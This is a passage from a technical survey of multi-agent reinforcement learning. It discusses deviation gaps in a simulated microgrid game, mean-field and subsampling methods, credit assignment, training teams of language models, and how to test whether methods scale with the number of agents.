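| Stage-based V-learning | 3.64 ± 0.16 | 3.65 | 12.85 ± 0.03 |
| Stage-based V-learning, adaptive stages | 3.58 ± 0.09 | 3.68 | 12.87 ± 0.04 |
| IPPO | 3.57 ± 0.13 | not reported | 13.07 ± 0.14 |
| MASAC | 3.76 ± 0.01 | not reported | 12.61 ± 0.07 |
| Independent Double DQN | 8.12 ± 1.11 | not reported | 14.63 ± 0.57 |
| Fixed renewable rule | 16.78 | not applicable | 13.00 ± 0.03 |

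The comparison between training with and without aggregate feedback is the most informative because little else differs. The feedback lowers the gap by 0.40 yuan, or 11%, which is several times the uncertainty from five seeds. This is good evidence that the feedback helps in this game. Adaptive stages, the main idea of the March algorithm, make no clear difference. They lower the final gap by 0.06 yuan, well within the noise, and slightly raise the average gap during training.

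The advantage over IPPO is smaller. IPPO does not use the aggregate, and its gap is 0.25 yuan larger, but its households earn 0.19 yuan more. Households earn the most with Double DQN, but they also have much more to gain by deviating.

A gap of 3.3 yuan is still large, because it means that some household could raise its reward by about a quarter of the 12.9 yuan average by changing only its own policy. The training also seems to have changed behaviour only a little. The final gap is 0.1 yuan below the average over the whole training run. The two types of household consume 2.91 and 3.05 kilowatt-hours per period on average, while households that choose at random would consume 3. We estimate from the price formula, assuming typical weather, that random choices would earn about 12.5 yuan, 0.4 less than the learned policies.

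This is unsurprising, because the theorem guarantees little after 20,000 episodes. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound on the gap is 4.3 on the rescaled rewards, where the highest possible value is 5. Huang and colleagues also halved the bonus in their simulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to these runs.

They also measure the gap of the households' current policies, but the theorem covers the replay of old policies with a shared seed instead, and they don't report that gap. The current policies are independent of each other, so their gap measures the distance from a Nash equilibrium, and no result guarantees that this distance will shrink. The current policies' gap may also overstate the replay's, because in a state that has just begun a new stage, the current policy gives all purchases equal probability.

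The conversion to yuan also needs checking, because a household can't gain the reported 16.8 yuan by deviating from the fixed rule. Four kilowatt-hours are worth about 6.3 yuan to the households that value electricity most, and the price never falls below 0.50 yuan. Even if the price were that low in every period, such a household would earn at most about 26 yuan per episode. It already earns more than the average of 13 yuan under the rule, so it would gain less than about 13 yuan by deviating, and the other households would gain even less. Either the reported gaps or the conversion must be wrong. If the error affects all methods alike, their ranking still holds, but the 3.3 yuan for the learned policies could be too high.

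Neither paper's experiments vary N, so they provide no evidence about scaling. The fishing game has two agents and the grid has ten. Forecasts would probably be more accurate in a larger grid, because the price depends on average demand. If all households choose at random, the price varies by about 0.22 yuan per kilowatt-hour with ten households and by about 0.02 with a thousand. But accurate forecasts barely lower the error bound except near the end of an episode, so a larger population may not speed up learning much.

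## Teams and large populations: shared rewards, local states and mean-field methods

Suppose all ten households receive the same reward, which depends only on the total number of units they buy. This total can be anything from 0 to 20, so an operator who assigns the purchases can find the team optimum by trying 21 totals instead of 59,049 joint purchases. With N households there are 2N + 1 possible totals, so this search grows linearly with N, whereas the search for one hidden winning joint action grows exponentially.

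A standard test problem called the Gaussian squeeze has a reward of this form. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test a method described below. If x is the total, the shared reward is

$$r(x)=x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

With μ = 10 and σ = 5, totals of 10, 11 and 12 give rewards of 10.0, 10.57 and 10.23, so the team should buy 11 units. If each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the operator can try each of the 21 totals 100 times, which takes 2,100 rounds. The difference between two totals then has a standard error of 0.14, which is usually small enough to tell 11 from 12.

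The households still have to divide the 11 units. If each buys one unit with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, the total averages 11 but fluctuates, which lowers the expected reward to 10.17. A fixed arrangement, such as household 4 buying two units and everyone else one, avoids this loss.

The same approach works over several periods if the next state also depends on the purchases only through their total. The operator then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with 21 actions. For the 39 states and five periods of the simulated grid, the joint Q-function shrinks from 11.5 million entries to 4,095. A good single-agent learner finds the team optimum, not just an equilibrium, in about H³S(2N + 1)/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1, that is 10 million episodes for ten households and 20 million for twenty.

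### Private batteries bring the exponential back

This calculation assumes that the households share one battery. If each has its own battery with 13 levels, ten households have about 138 billion joint battery states, and twenty have about 2 × 10^22. The reward may still depend only on total purchases, but the best total now depends on whose batteries are empty.

V-learning doesn't solve this problem, because its bound is proportional to the number of states, S. With ten private batteries and the plant's three output levels, its bound for a CCE rises from 37 million episodes to about 4 × 10^17. An aggregative reward shrinks the reward table but doesn't reduce the number of states.

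### Replace the list with a distribution

If the households are interchangeable, the operator needs to know only how many batteries are empty, not which ones. Mean-field methods use this idea, which comes from the physics of large systems of identical particles. They replace the list of agents with the distribution of their states and actions.

Suppose each battery is empty, half full or full, and each household can buy 0, 1 or 2 units. A household is then in one of nine combinations of state and action. By the dots-and-dividers count used earlier for actions, N households have

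$$\binom{N+8}{8}$$

possible distributions over these nine combinations.

| What a table has to list | 10 households | 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| Joint states | 59,049 | 5 × 10^47 |
| Joint states with joint actions | 3.5 billion | 3 × 10^95 |
| Distributions of states | 66 | 5,151 |
| Distributions of states and actions | 43,758 | 352 billion |

The last row grows like N^8, which is polynomial, but 352 billion entries are far too many to learn one by one. With 13 battery levels there are 39 combinations of state and action, and a hundred households can be distributed across them in about 10^34 ways.

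Counting loses no information if the households are interchangeable. A method becomes approximate only when it treats the population as infinite, so that shares become probabilities. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes the Gaussian squeeze as having an exact mean-field structure only in this limit, but for the one-step version the total is exact at every N.

*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) distinguishes mean-field control from mean-field games. In mean-field control, a team learns one common policy that serves the whole population, which corresponds to the team optimum. In a mean-field game, a typical agent responds as well as it can to the population. This corresponds to a Nash equilibrium when the agent's policy also reproduces the population it was responding to.

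### Two early methods

Yang and colleagues wanted to shrink the joint Q-function. They assumed that agent i's Q-value is the average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j}Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of neighbours. They then wrote each neighbour's action as the mean action plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion cancel. Dropping the second-order terms leaves $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$, where $\bar a_i$ lists the share of neighbours choosing each action.

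With a finite set of actions, this last step need not lose anything, because an average of pairwise terms is already a sum weighted by those shares. The restriction comes from the pairwise assumption, which can't describe a fuse that blows only when seven of nine neighbours buy, because no single pair determines that. In practice, Yang and colleagues train a neural network on the state, the agent's own action and the shares, which can still learn the threshold.

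Their proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires every one-step game encountered in training to have an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point, where no agent is hurt when the others deviate. They acknowledge that this condition is strong and report that learning succeeded in practice without it. The method still takes the full state s as an input, so it handles joint actions but not private batteries.

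*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) dealt with both. A central controller observes the distribution μ of the households' states and announces a rule h, for example "buy two units with probability 0.7 if your battery is empty". In an infinite population, chance averages out, so μ and h together determine the next distribution exactly. The controller therefore faces a single-agent problem whose state is μ and whose action is h.

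Both μ and h are continuous, so the algorithm estimates Q-values at selected points and interpolates between them. Its sample complexity doesn't depend on N but can still be large. With steps of 0.1, there are 66 distributions over three battery levels, and h assigns one of 66 distributions over purchases to each level. That makes 66⁴, or about 19 million, combinations of μ and h.

Treating the population as infinite introduces an error of order 1/√N. If each battery is independently empty with probability one half, the share of empty batteries has a standard deviation of 0.05 for a hundred batteries and 0.005 for ten thousand. Gu and colleagues assume that agents are identical and that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the distribution. In a simulated network with traffic congestion, their algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods once N exceeded about 50.

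### Learn with a small sample of the population

A table of exact distributions grows with N, though only polynomially. The SUBSAMPLE-MFQ algorithm removes this growth by learning with only k of the N households (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024, *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

The model has one global agent, such as a grid operator, and N interchangeable local agents. The team's reward in one step is

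$$r(s,a)=r_g(s_g,a_g)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i)$$

where the subscript g marks the operator's state and action. A household's next state depends on its own state and action and on the operator's state. The operator's next state depends only on its own state and action. Households therefore affect each other only when the operator looks at their states and responds. A price that automatically rises with total demand, as in the simulated grid, doesn't fit this model. A price that the operator sets in advance does.

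Training takes place in a simulator:

1. Choose k households and ignore the rest. The small team's reward averages over k households instead of N.
2. Set all Q-values to zero. Each Q-value belongs to a combination of the operator's state and action, one household's state and action, and the distribution of the other k − 1 households.
3. For each combination, draw m possible next states. Replace the Q-value with the immediate reward plus γ times the average of the best next Q-values, where γ is the discount factor.
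4. Repeat the third step until the values settle. The policy then picks the joint action with the highest Q-value.

This policy is for a team of k, so the full population has to imitate such teams. At every step, the operator draws a new random sample of k households, looks at their states, and takes the action the policy assigns to the operator. Each household also draws a new sample of k − 1 others at every step, adds itself, and takes the action the policy assigns to it.

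With three battery levels and three purchases, a team of ten has 43,758 distributions, whether it stands for a hundred households or a million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the team optimum by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{N-k+1}{2Nk}\,\ln\frac{40\,|S_l||A_l||A_g|\,k^{|A_l|+1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}+\frac{4}{\sqrt k}$$

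where |S_l| and |A_l| are the numbers of states and actions of one household, and |A_g| is the number of the operator's actions. For large N, the fraction (N − k + 1)/(2Nk) is close to 1/(2k), so the error shrinks like 1/√k, ignoring logarithms, and doesn't grow with N.

The constants in the bound are large. With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. If the operator also has three actions, the bound stays above 10 until k reaches about 1,900, so it guarantees nothing for smaller samples. Anand and colleagues highlight setting k proportional to log N, which makes the running time grow only as a power of log N. But the error then shrinks as 1/√(log N), so halving it would require going from a hundred households to a hundred million.

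The first experiment has eight local agents and a global agent on a 6 × 6 grid, and the agents earn rewards for moving around the global agent in a certain pattern. The total reward rises steadily with k, but using a k below eight reduces it only a little. The theorem's formula for m, the number of draws per update, gives more than 10^44 draws for this task even at k = 2, while the experiment used 20. The method evidently works with far less data than the proof requires, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

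A second experiment uses a version of the Gaussian squeeze with 8 and 50 agents. As k increases, the reward rises and computing time grows rapidly. The result is weak evidence about coordination because, as Anand and colleagues define the task, an agent's action affects no one's next state and incurs no extra penalty as long as it doesn't exceed the agent's own state. Always choosing 0 is therefore optimal whatever the others do. The task also falls outside the theorem's model, because its global state is the rounded average of the local states.

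A sequel, *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), drops the requirement that households see each other. The operator sees k households, and each household sees only its own state and the operator's. The operator improves its policy while the households keep theirs fixed, then the households improve a common policy while the operator's stays fixed. Every real improvement raises the shared reward, so the process eventually settles. It reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of order 1/√k ignoring logarithms, but this may not be the team optimum. In the earlier two-household example, a team can be stuck at a total payoff of 8 when 11 is possible.

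### Small deviations can grow

An error of 1/√N sounds harmless for a large population, but it can grow from step to step. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study this in mean-field games. Let L measure how strongly a small change in the distribution now can change the distribution one step later. If N agents all play the mean-field equilibrium, the deviation gap is at most of order

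$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}$$

or H³/√N when L = 1. For L above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This growth does occur in a constructed game with six states and two actions. Half of the agents are expected to start on the left and half on the right. Every two steps, the agents choose sides again, and a disproportionate share choose the more crowded side. Any deviation from an even split grows fivefold each time, until all the agents are on one side.

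With ten thousand agents, a typical initial share on the more crowded side is 50.5%. It grows to 52.5%, then 62.5%, and reaches 100% after six steps. With a million agents, the share starts at about 50.05% and reaches 100% after ten steps. Having a hundred times as many agents therefore delays the collapse by only four steps. In the mean-field solution, the split stays even throughout, so its policy is wrong for most of a long episode. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, the deviation gap is proportional to H, which is the worst possible up to a constant factor.

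The bound doesn't grow exponentially if an agent's next state is independent of the population, as with a private battery whose level depends only on its owner's purchases. Ignoring constants, the bound is then H³/√N, though with H = 5 it still takes about 1.6 million agents to bring it down to 0.1. The bound for SUBSAMPLE-MFQ doesn't grow exponentially either, because the model excludes direct effects between households.

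The policies that Yardim and colleagues study depend on the time and the agent's own state but not on the observed distribution, whereas the controller of Gu and colleagues observes the distribution at every step. If 52.5% of the agents are on one side, this controller can react before the imbalance grows. The approximation is still not exact, but being able to react early is a good reason to let agents observe the aggregate during execution as well as training.

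Averaging also does not remove shocks that hit everyone. A cold night empties many batteries at once, however many households there are. Carmona and Laurière call such shocks common noise, and in their models the population distribution stays random even when N is infinite. The state then has to include the weather.

Real households also differ. Anand and colleagues handle this by making an agent's type a fixed part of its state, which makes the table larger. Two types, three battery levels and three purchases make 18 combinations, so a sample of ten households has 8.4 million possible distributions instead of 43,758. If every agent is different, or interacts with only a few neighbours, Carmona and Laurière point to methods that use the network between agents and keep their identities.

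A mean-field game does not always make the computation easy either. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, even if the transition rule does not depend on the population and rewards are linear in the distribution.

### One shared reward hides who earned it

Teams also have a problem unrelated to the size of a table. If the shared reward rises after ten households have all changed their purchases, it is hard to tell which of them caused the rise. Working this out is called credit assignment.

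Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), measured how much a shared reward slows learning. In their example, each of N agents has two actions. One action earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but the agents don't know which is which. The global reward is the average of the local rewards. This is the partial-credit version of the game with a hidden winning joint action, so an operator who switches one agent at a time needs at most N + 1 trials.

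No method can do much better if it sees only the global reward. With a hundred agents, each trial returns one of 101 possible values. Six trials can therefore produce about 10^12 different records, so a deterministic learner can end up with at most that many policies. Any single policy comes within 0.1 of the optimum in at most one out of about 80 trillion of the possible games. All 10^12 policies together cover less than 2% of them, so in most games the learner fails. In general, learning a policy within 0.05 of the optimum takes at least

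$$\frac{0.32N-\ln 4}{\ln(N+1)}$$

trials, which is seven for a hundred agents. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, Bagnell and Ng suggest that a learner might need on the order of 100,000 days. Their formula gives about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

If each agent sees its local reward, one trial is enough in this example, because each agent switches actions only if it earned 0. For games with several steps, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needed grows only like log N. The logarithm appears because the estimates for all N agents must be accurate at once.

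This result requires that the agents know which neighbours affect them, that the number of such neighbours stays bounded as N grows, and that the exploration policy reaches every local situation. If an agent's next state depends on five batteries, each equally likely to be at any of three levels, then a particular combination of levels and one of three equally likely purchases has probability 1/729 in the first step. The number of trials needed therefore grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood, though not with the size of the population. After estimating the model, the agents still have to solve it, which may take a lot of computation.

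Their demonstration adds noise by giving each of 400 agents a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 for the right action and 0.2 for the wrong one. The global reward is much less informative than an agent's own reward, as a simple calculation shows. An agent that sees its own reward needs about seven trials to estimate the effect of its action with a standard error of half the effect's true size. If it sees only the average reward, it needs roughly 3,000 trials because the other 399 rewards also vary randomly.

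A reward that depends on an aggregate can remove part of this problem. If the shared reward is a known function of total purchases, each household can work out how each of its possible choices would affect the team's immediate reward. Computing exact credit for a general reward takes far more computation. The Shapley value, for example, averages an agent's contribution over all the groups it could join, and a hundred agents can form about 10^30 groups.

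Agents that learn only from local rewards can ignore the harm they do to others. A household, for example, will keep buying cheap electricity even if this drains the shared battery and lowers everyone's later rewards. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) seek a compromise between local and shared rewards. Their policy gradient credits agent j with agent i's rewards only from the first step at which j's action could have affected i.

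Suppose a thousand households stand in a row and each can affect only its next-door neighbours within one step, so an effect takes ten steps to travel ten houses. With γ = 0.9, the bound Le and Ta prove is about 50 times lower than their bound for the ordinary gradient with a global reward. But if everyone pays a price that depends on total demand, every household affects every other one immediately, and the advantage disappears. Aggregates help in cases like this, where each agent has many weak connections instead of the few strong ones that suit a dependence graph. Both bounds guarantee only a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the team optimum.

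### Teams of language-model agents

Several groups now train teams of language models with a shared reward, for example a planner, a solver and a checker that take turns writing one answer. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask whether such a team needs fewer samples than one model that writes the whole answer. Their bounds depend on $d$, the number of trainable parameters in the single model, and $d_i$, the number in agent $i$.

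If the answer splits into N independent parts with separate rewards, the agents can learn from the same samples in parallel, and the hardest part determines how many samples they need. With d/N parameters per agent, the team's bound is about 1/N of the single model's. If each agent is instead a full copy of the single model, this advantage disappears.

If later parts depend on earlier ones, the team's bound is larger than the single model's by a factor of about

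$$N^2\,\frac{\sum_i d_i}{d}$$

For three agents with a third of the parameters each, this factor is 9. Su and Wu attribute the N² to errors that spread from one agent to the next. But a team whose agents take turns writing one answer is also a single policy with $\sum_i d_i$ parameters, so their theorem for one model seems to apply and gives a bound without the N². The penalty therefore seems to be an artifact of the proof. Comparing two upper bounds also can't show which method needs more samples.

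Forcing a task into independent parts can also slow learning. If the split reward differs from the true reward by up to α, the number of samples needed grows like 1/(ε − 2α)². With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, this is 25 times as many as with a perfect split, and with α = 0.05 the guarantee no longer holds. In experiments on school mathematics problems with a small language model, the team learned faster than a single model when the parts were separate questions, but slower when one agent did the thinking and the next gave the solution.

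*COSAC* (2026) tests credit assignment directly. Four small language models answer multiple-choice science questions in turn, and the method estimates each agent's contribution from the option it selected. It therefore considers only five actions (four options and "no answer") instead of an enormous number of possible texts. When the team had to agree on the correct answer, the final reward was 0.91 with individual credit and 0.84 with a shared-reward baseline. When the reward depended on individual correctness instead, the baseline ended slightly ahead, within the margin of error. The test used only ten questions, chosen because the agents initially disagreed on them, and it did not measure how the benefit changes with more agents.

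The choice of baseline can distort credit. Many training methods for language models compare each reward with an average. If a planner usually earns 0.8 and a checker 0.3, a shared average of 0.55 makes almost everything the planner does look good and almost everything the checker does look bad. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method from February 2026 that avoids this by comparing each agent's rewards only with its own past rewards.

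The number of agents, N, may not be fixed. In some systems, one model decides during the task whether to start more agents and what to ask them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes eight levels at which a method can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token, and finds little work on assigning credit to these decisions or to the messages between agents. Because the policy affects N in such a system, a bound for a fixed N doesn't cover the decision to add another agent.

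## Set a sample budget and test whether the method scales

Suppose the grid operator wants ten households to learn a CCE and will accept a deviation gap of ε = 0.5. The grid has S = 39 states, A_max = 3 purchases and H = 5 periods. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound that Jin and colleagues prove for V-learning gives

$$K=\frac{H^5SA_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{3125\cdot 39\cdot 3}{0.25}\approx 1.5\times 10^{6}$$

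episodes. The bound for a table of joint actions gives

$$K=\frac{H^4S^2\cdot 3^{10}}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{625\cdot 1521\cdot 59{,}049}{0.25}\approx 2.2\times 10^{11}$$

With twenty households, the first budget stays the same and the second grows to 1.3 × 10^16 episodes. A simulator that runs a thousand episodes per second would finish the first in 24 minutes. The second would take seven years for ten households and about 420,000 years for twenty.

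On the grid's scale, a tolerance of 0.5 is worth 5 yuan per household per episode, which is large when households in the simulation earned only about 13 yuan. It seems strict because it is a tenth of the highest possible total reward. Choosing ε in the units that matter to the agents, here yuan, and converting it afterwards is safer.

The number of episodes, K, is often fixed in advance. Solving the first formula for ε then gives the guaranteed gap, √(H⁵SA_max/K), which is the 4.3 quoted earlier for 20,000 episodes. No gap can exceed 5, so that guarantee is almost uninformative.

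### What the bound is good for

An upper bound gives a budget that is enough for every game of the given size, so a smaller budget may still work in a particular game. In the microgrid experiment, Huang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.33 after 20,000 episodes, though not for the replay that the theorem covers. A budget of 1.5 million episodes is not safe, however, because that figure leaves out the bound's logarithmic factor and constant. With a 1% probability of failure, the logarithm alone raises it to about 45 million, before the constant is applied.

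For ε = 0.5, the lower bound of H³SA_max/ε² is 58,500 episodes. So the hardest games of this size need between 58,500 and 1.5 million episodes, up to constants and logarithms, though a particular game may need far fewer.

Ratios between budgets are more informative than the totals. According to the V-learning bound, doubling S doubles the budget and doubling H multiplies it by 32. We can test these predictions on small versions of the problem.

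A pilot run can supply the missing constant. If the gap is 0.8 after 5,000 episodes and 0.4 after 20,000, it is falling like 1/√K and should reach 0.1 after about 320,000. This works only if the curve has that shape. When a gap falls like 1/√K, its average over the run is about twice its final value. In the microgrid experiment, the average was just 3% above the final value, so the curve was almost flat and we can't extrapolate from it. A pilot should also record the gap before training, because a small final gap means little if random choices already gave a small gap.

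### Episodes are only one cost

All agents learn from the same episodes, but each must still act, update and store its policy. The table assumes 1.5 million episodes and 39 states throughout.

| Cost | 10 households | 20 households | 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Decisions, N·H·K | 73 million | 146 million | 7.3 billion |
| Probabilities stored for the replay | 219 million | 439 million | 22 billion |
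| Memory at 4 bytes each | 0.9 GB | 1.8 GB | 88 GB |

If each household has its own computer, each computer needs 88 MB of memory regardless of the number of households. When one computer simulates all of them, the work grows in proportion to their number, so a thousand households take a hundred times as much work as ten.

Papers count training samples differently. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains between 10 and 500 agents in a model of an economy. With soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that rewards varied behaviour, the final reward hardly depends on the number of agents. Each agent gets 100,000 updates regardless of population size, so the total grows linearly with the number of agents, from 1 million to 50 million.

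*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports a training time that doesn't grow with the number of buildings. The method trains one policy for each of two building types, which takes 26.7 minutes in total on a 16-core processor, and uses the same two policies for anywhere from 7 to 1,000 buildings. Execution time grows in proportion to the number of buildings. The method is designed for separable dynamics, so this result does not apply to households that draw on a shared battery.

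### Measure the deviation gap

If the agents' policies are independent and depend only on the current period and state, we can compute the gap exactly in a small game. We keep everyone else's policies fixed and work backwards from the last period to find the most that household i could earn:

$$B_{i,h}(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a,\mathbf a_{-i})+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a,\mathbf a_{-i})\,B_{i,h+1}(s')\Big]$$

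with $B_{i,H+1}=0$. Replacing the maximum with an average over household i's own policy gives what it earns now. The difference in the first period is what household i could gain, and the largest such gain is the deviation gap.

In each state, the expectation is taken over every combination of purchases the neighbours could make. In the grid, rewards and battery levels depend only on how many neighbours choose each amount, so even with a hundred households there are only 5,050 cases to average over. An aggregate can therefore make the gap measurable even in games where it doesn't speed up learning.

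This recursion doesn't work for V-learning's replay of old policies. A deviating household can watch the battery level and infer which old episodes the others are replaying, so its best purchase in period 3 may depend on what happened in periods 1 and 2. We would have to track the whole history or train a deviating agent with memory.

Training a deviating agent is also the usual method for large games. We freeze all policies except one and train a new agent in that position, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact gaps in two small poker games and trains a new PPO agent against the fixed policy in larger games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate deep Q-learning agent for each seat in Liar's Poker and turns off random exploration when measuring the agent's winnings. These winnings are only a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more.

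*Mean-Field Diffuser* trains deviating agents with three different methods and keeps the largest gain. This is better than relying on one method, but all three may miss the same profitable deviation. Comparing the trained agent's gain with the exact answer in a small game can help check for this. If the agent finds a gain of 0.24 where the true gap is 0.33, the gain it finds with a thousand agents is probably too low as well. The deviating agent also needs enough training at every N. Otherwise, the measured gap may fall as N grows only because the deviating agent got worse.

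Noise can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose no household can gain by deviating, but each estimated gain has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of ten estimates will be about 0.08 on average, and the largest of a hundred about 0.13, so the measured gap grows with N even though the true gap is zero. To avoid this, we can pick the household with the largest gain on one set of episodes and then measure its gain on new ones.

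Rewards can't replace measuring the gap, because they measure what the agents earn together, while the gap depends on what each agent could have earned by acting differently. In the microgrid experiment, Double DQN had both the highest reward and the largest gap of the learning methods.

### Design the scaling test

Tests at only one or two agent counts can't show how the number of episodes needed grows with the number of agents. Suppose it doubles with every ten agents added. Going from 10 to 20 agents then doubles the number of episodes, just as linear growth would. By 80 agents, the number has grown 128-fold, compared with 8-fold under linear growth. Testing 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents is therefore more informative than testing 10, 12, 14 and 16.

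The rest of the problem has to stay comparable as we add households. The simulated grid has a power plant and a 12 kWh battery sized for ten households. If we add ten more households and change nothing else, electricity becomes scarcer and we are testing a different problem. If we double the battery's capacity and still count in whole kilowatt-hours, the battery has 25 charge levels instead of 13. The number of states S then rises from 39 to 75, which nearly doubles V-learning's bound. Counting in 2 kWh steps keeps S at 39.

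Rewards should have the same range at every N, but rescaling them can make a method look successful when it isn't. Suppose every agent in a one-step game receives the average of N individual rewards, each between 0 and 1 and dependent on only one agent's action. No agent can change the average by more than 1/N, so with a hundred agents even random choices have a gap of at most 0.01. It helps to report the gap for random choices next to the gap for trained agents at each N.

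*Mean-Field Diffuser* shows how much the divisor matters. It divides the gap by r_max·H/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward and γ is the discount factor. A discounted total is at most r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so two totals differ by at most twice that, and the divided gap is at most 2/H. In the paper's battle game, H = 100, so the limit is 0.02. The paper reports a divided gap below 0.05, which any policy would achieve.

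At each N, we then train several learners for the same number of episodes:

- the method itself
- the same learner with the aggregate hidden
- a general method that needs no aggregate, such as V-learning
- a table of joint actions, for as long as it remains affordable

Feeding a neural network the aggregate from a different, randomly chosen episode hides the true aggregate without changing the network's size. If a method uses the aggregate to work out what other purchases would have earned, it has only bandit feedback once the aggregate is hidden.

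*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in a one-step routing game. The game has 25 combinations of origin and destination with 16 routes each, so the full population distribution has 400 entries, but travel times depend only on the loads on 56 roads. Six models predict rewards using the same data and training procedure, and differ only in the information they receive about the population. One receives nothing, and another receives the exact road loads. A model that learns its own summary from a sample of the population predicts rewards better than models that ignore or only partly use the structure, and its policies are closer to equilibrium. With enough data, it approaches the models that are given the true road loads. Because the experiment treats the population as infinite, it doesn't show how the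 value of the aggregate changes with N.

If the gap stays flat both with and without the aggregate as N grows, the method scales, but not because of the aggregate. The theory predicts this result for CCE. If the gap stays flat only with the aggregate, that is good evidence that the aggregate matters.

The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference we want to detect. The microgrid experiment would need about 38 seeds per method, rather than five, for the small effect of adaptive stages on the final gap to reach twice its standard error. Hyperparameters also need equally careful tuning at every N, because a baseline tuned for ten agents may fail at eighty only because its settings don't suit the larger number.

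### Tests that vary the number of agents

In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) test their method, SALT, with 2 to 128 agents that must reach an equal number of targets on a grid. SALT trains one policy that steers a single agent to a given target, then assigns targets to agents to minimize the total expected cost. The paper compares SALT with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees all agents.

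| Study | Agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pezzetti and colleagues | 2 to 128 | SALT reaches 99% of targets with 128 agents; MAPPO fails to reach 70% with 8 |
| *Mean-Field Diffuser* | 100 to 10,000 | Methods that model all agents jointly fall below 20% of normalised return at 10,000 |
| *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* | 10 to 1,000 | Constant training cost, linear execution time |
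| *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 10 to 500 | Similar final reward at a constant number of updates per agent |

In the SALT experiment, each method had a budget of 2 billion interactions per run. Where SALT and MAPPO reached the same success rate, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions. This is strong evidence for building known structure into a method. SALT relies on the fact that agents don't affect each other's movements, while MAPPO has to learn both which agent goes where and how to get there.

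The experiment is weaker evidence about the curse of multiagents. Pezzetti and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure to the exponential number of joint states and actions, but MAPPO doesn't store a table of them. Its critic receives 6N + 1 numbers, or 49 for eight agents. MAPPO may have failed because of credit assignment or its settings. The grid also grows in proportion to N to keep the density of targets constant, so the largest test has 64 times as many cells as the smallest. The count of interactions also leaves out the time SALT takes to compute an exact assignment, which is proportional to N³ and therefore 4,096 times as long for 128 agents as for 8.

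*Mean-Field Diffuser* learns from recorded data instead of new episodes. Its return improves with N and levels off beyond 5,000 agents, while the methods that model all agents jointly get worse beyond 500. In its version of the hidden-aggregate test, removing the interaction with the population lowers the normalised return by 25 points on average, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. That comparison uses 1,000 agents, so it doesn't show whether the benefit grows with N.

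### When the aggregate fails

| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregate arrives late | Rewards computed from it differ from those received, mainly when demand changes | Shift the aggregate by one period and compare again |
| The aggregate is noisy | The gap stops falling, at a level that depends on the size of the sample | Sample more agents |
| It leaves out an agent type | Errors depend on who acted, and the swap test fails between types | Keep a separate aggregate for each type |
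| The population changes | The gap jumps when agents join or leave | Use averages, give the policy N as an input, and measure the gap again |
| It has too many values | Most values occur once or never, and hiding the aggregate makes no difference | Merge values or learn a smaller summary |

The simplest check takes one line of code. A household can put its own purchase and the announced total into its reward formula and compare the result with what it actually earned. If the total is exact and timely, the two match. If they don't match, the rewards it computes for other purchases are wrong too.

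Noise that averages out to zero does little harm when the reward is linear in the aggregate, but it does more when the reward is curved. In the routing game of Makkar and colleagues, for example, travel time includes the square of a road's load. If a road carries 5% of the traffic and we estimate this from 100 sampled drivers, the squared load comes out 19% too high on average. With 1,000 drivers, the error is 1.9%. Part of their error bound therefore shrinks only when each sample includes more of the population, and would remain even with unlimited episodes.

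Keeping a separate aggregate for each type may take more data, and Carmona and Laurière leave open how much each type needs.

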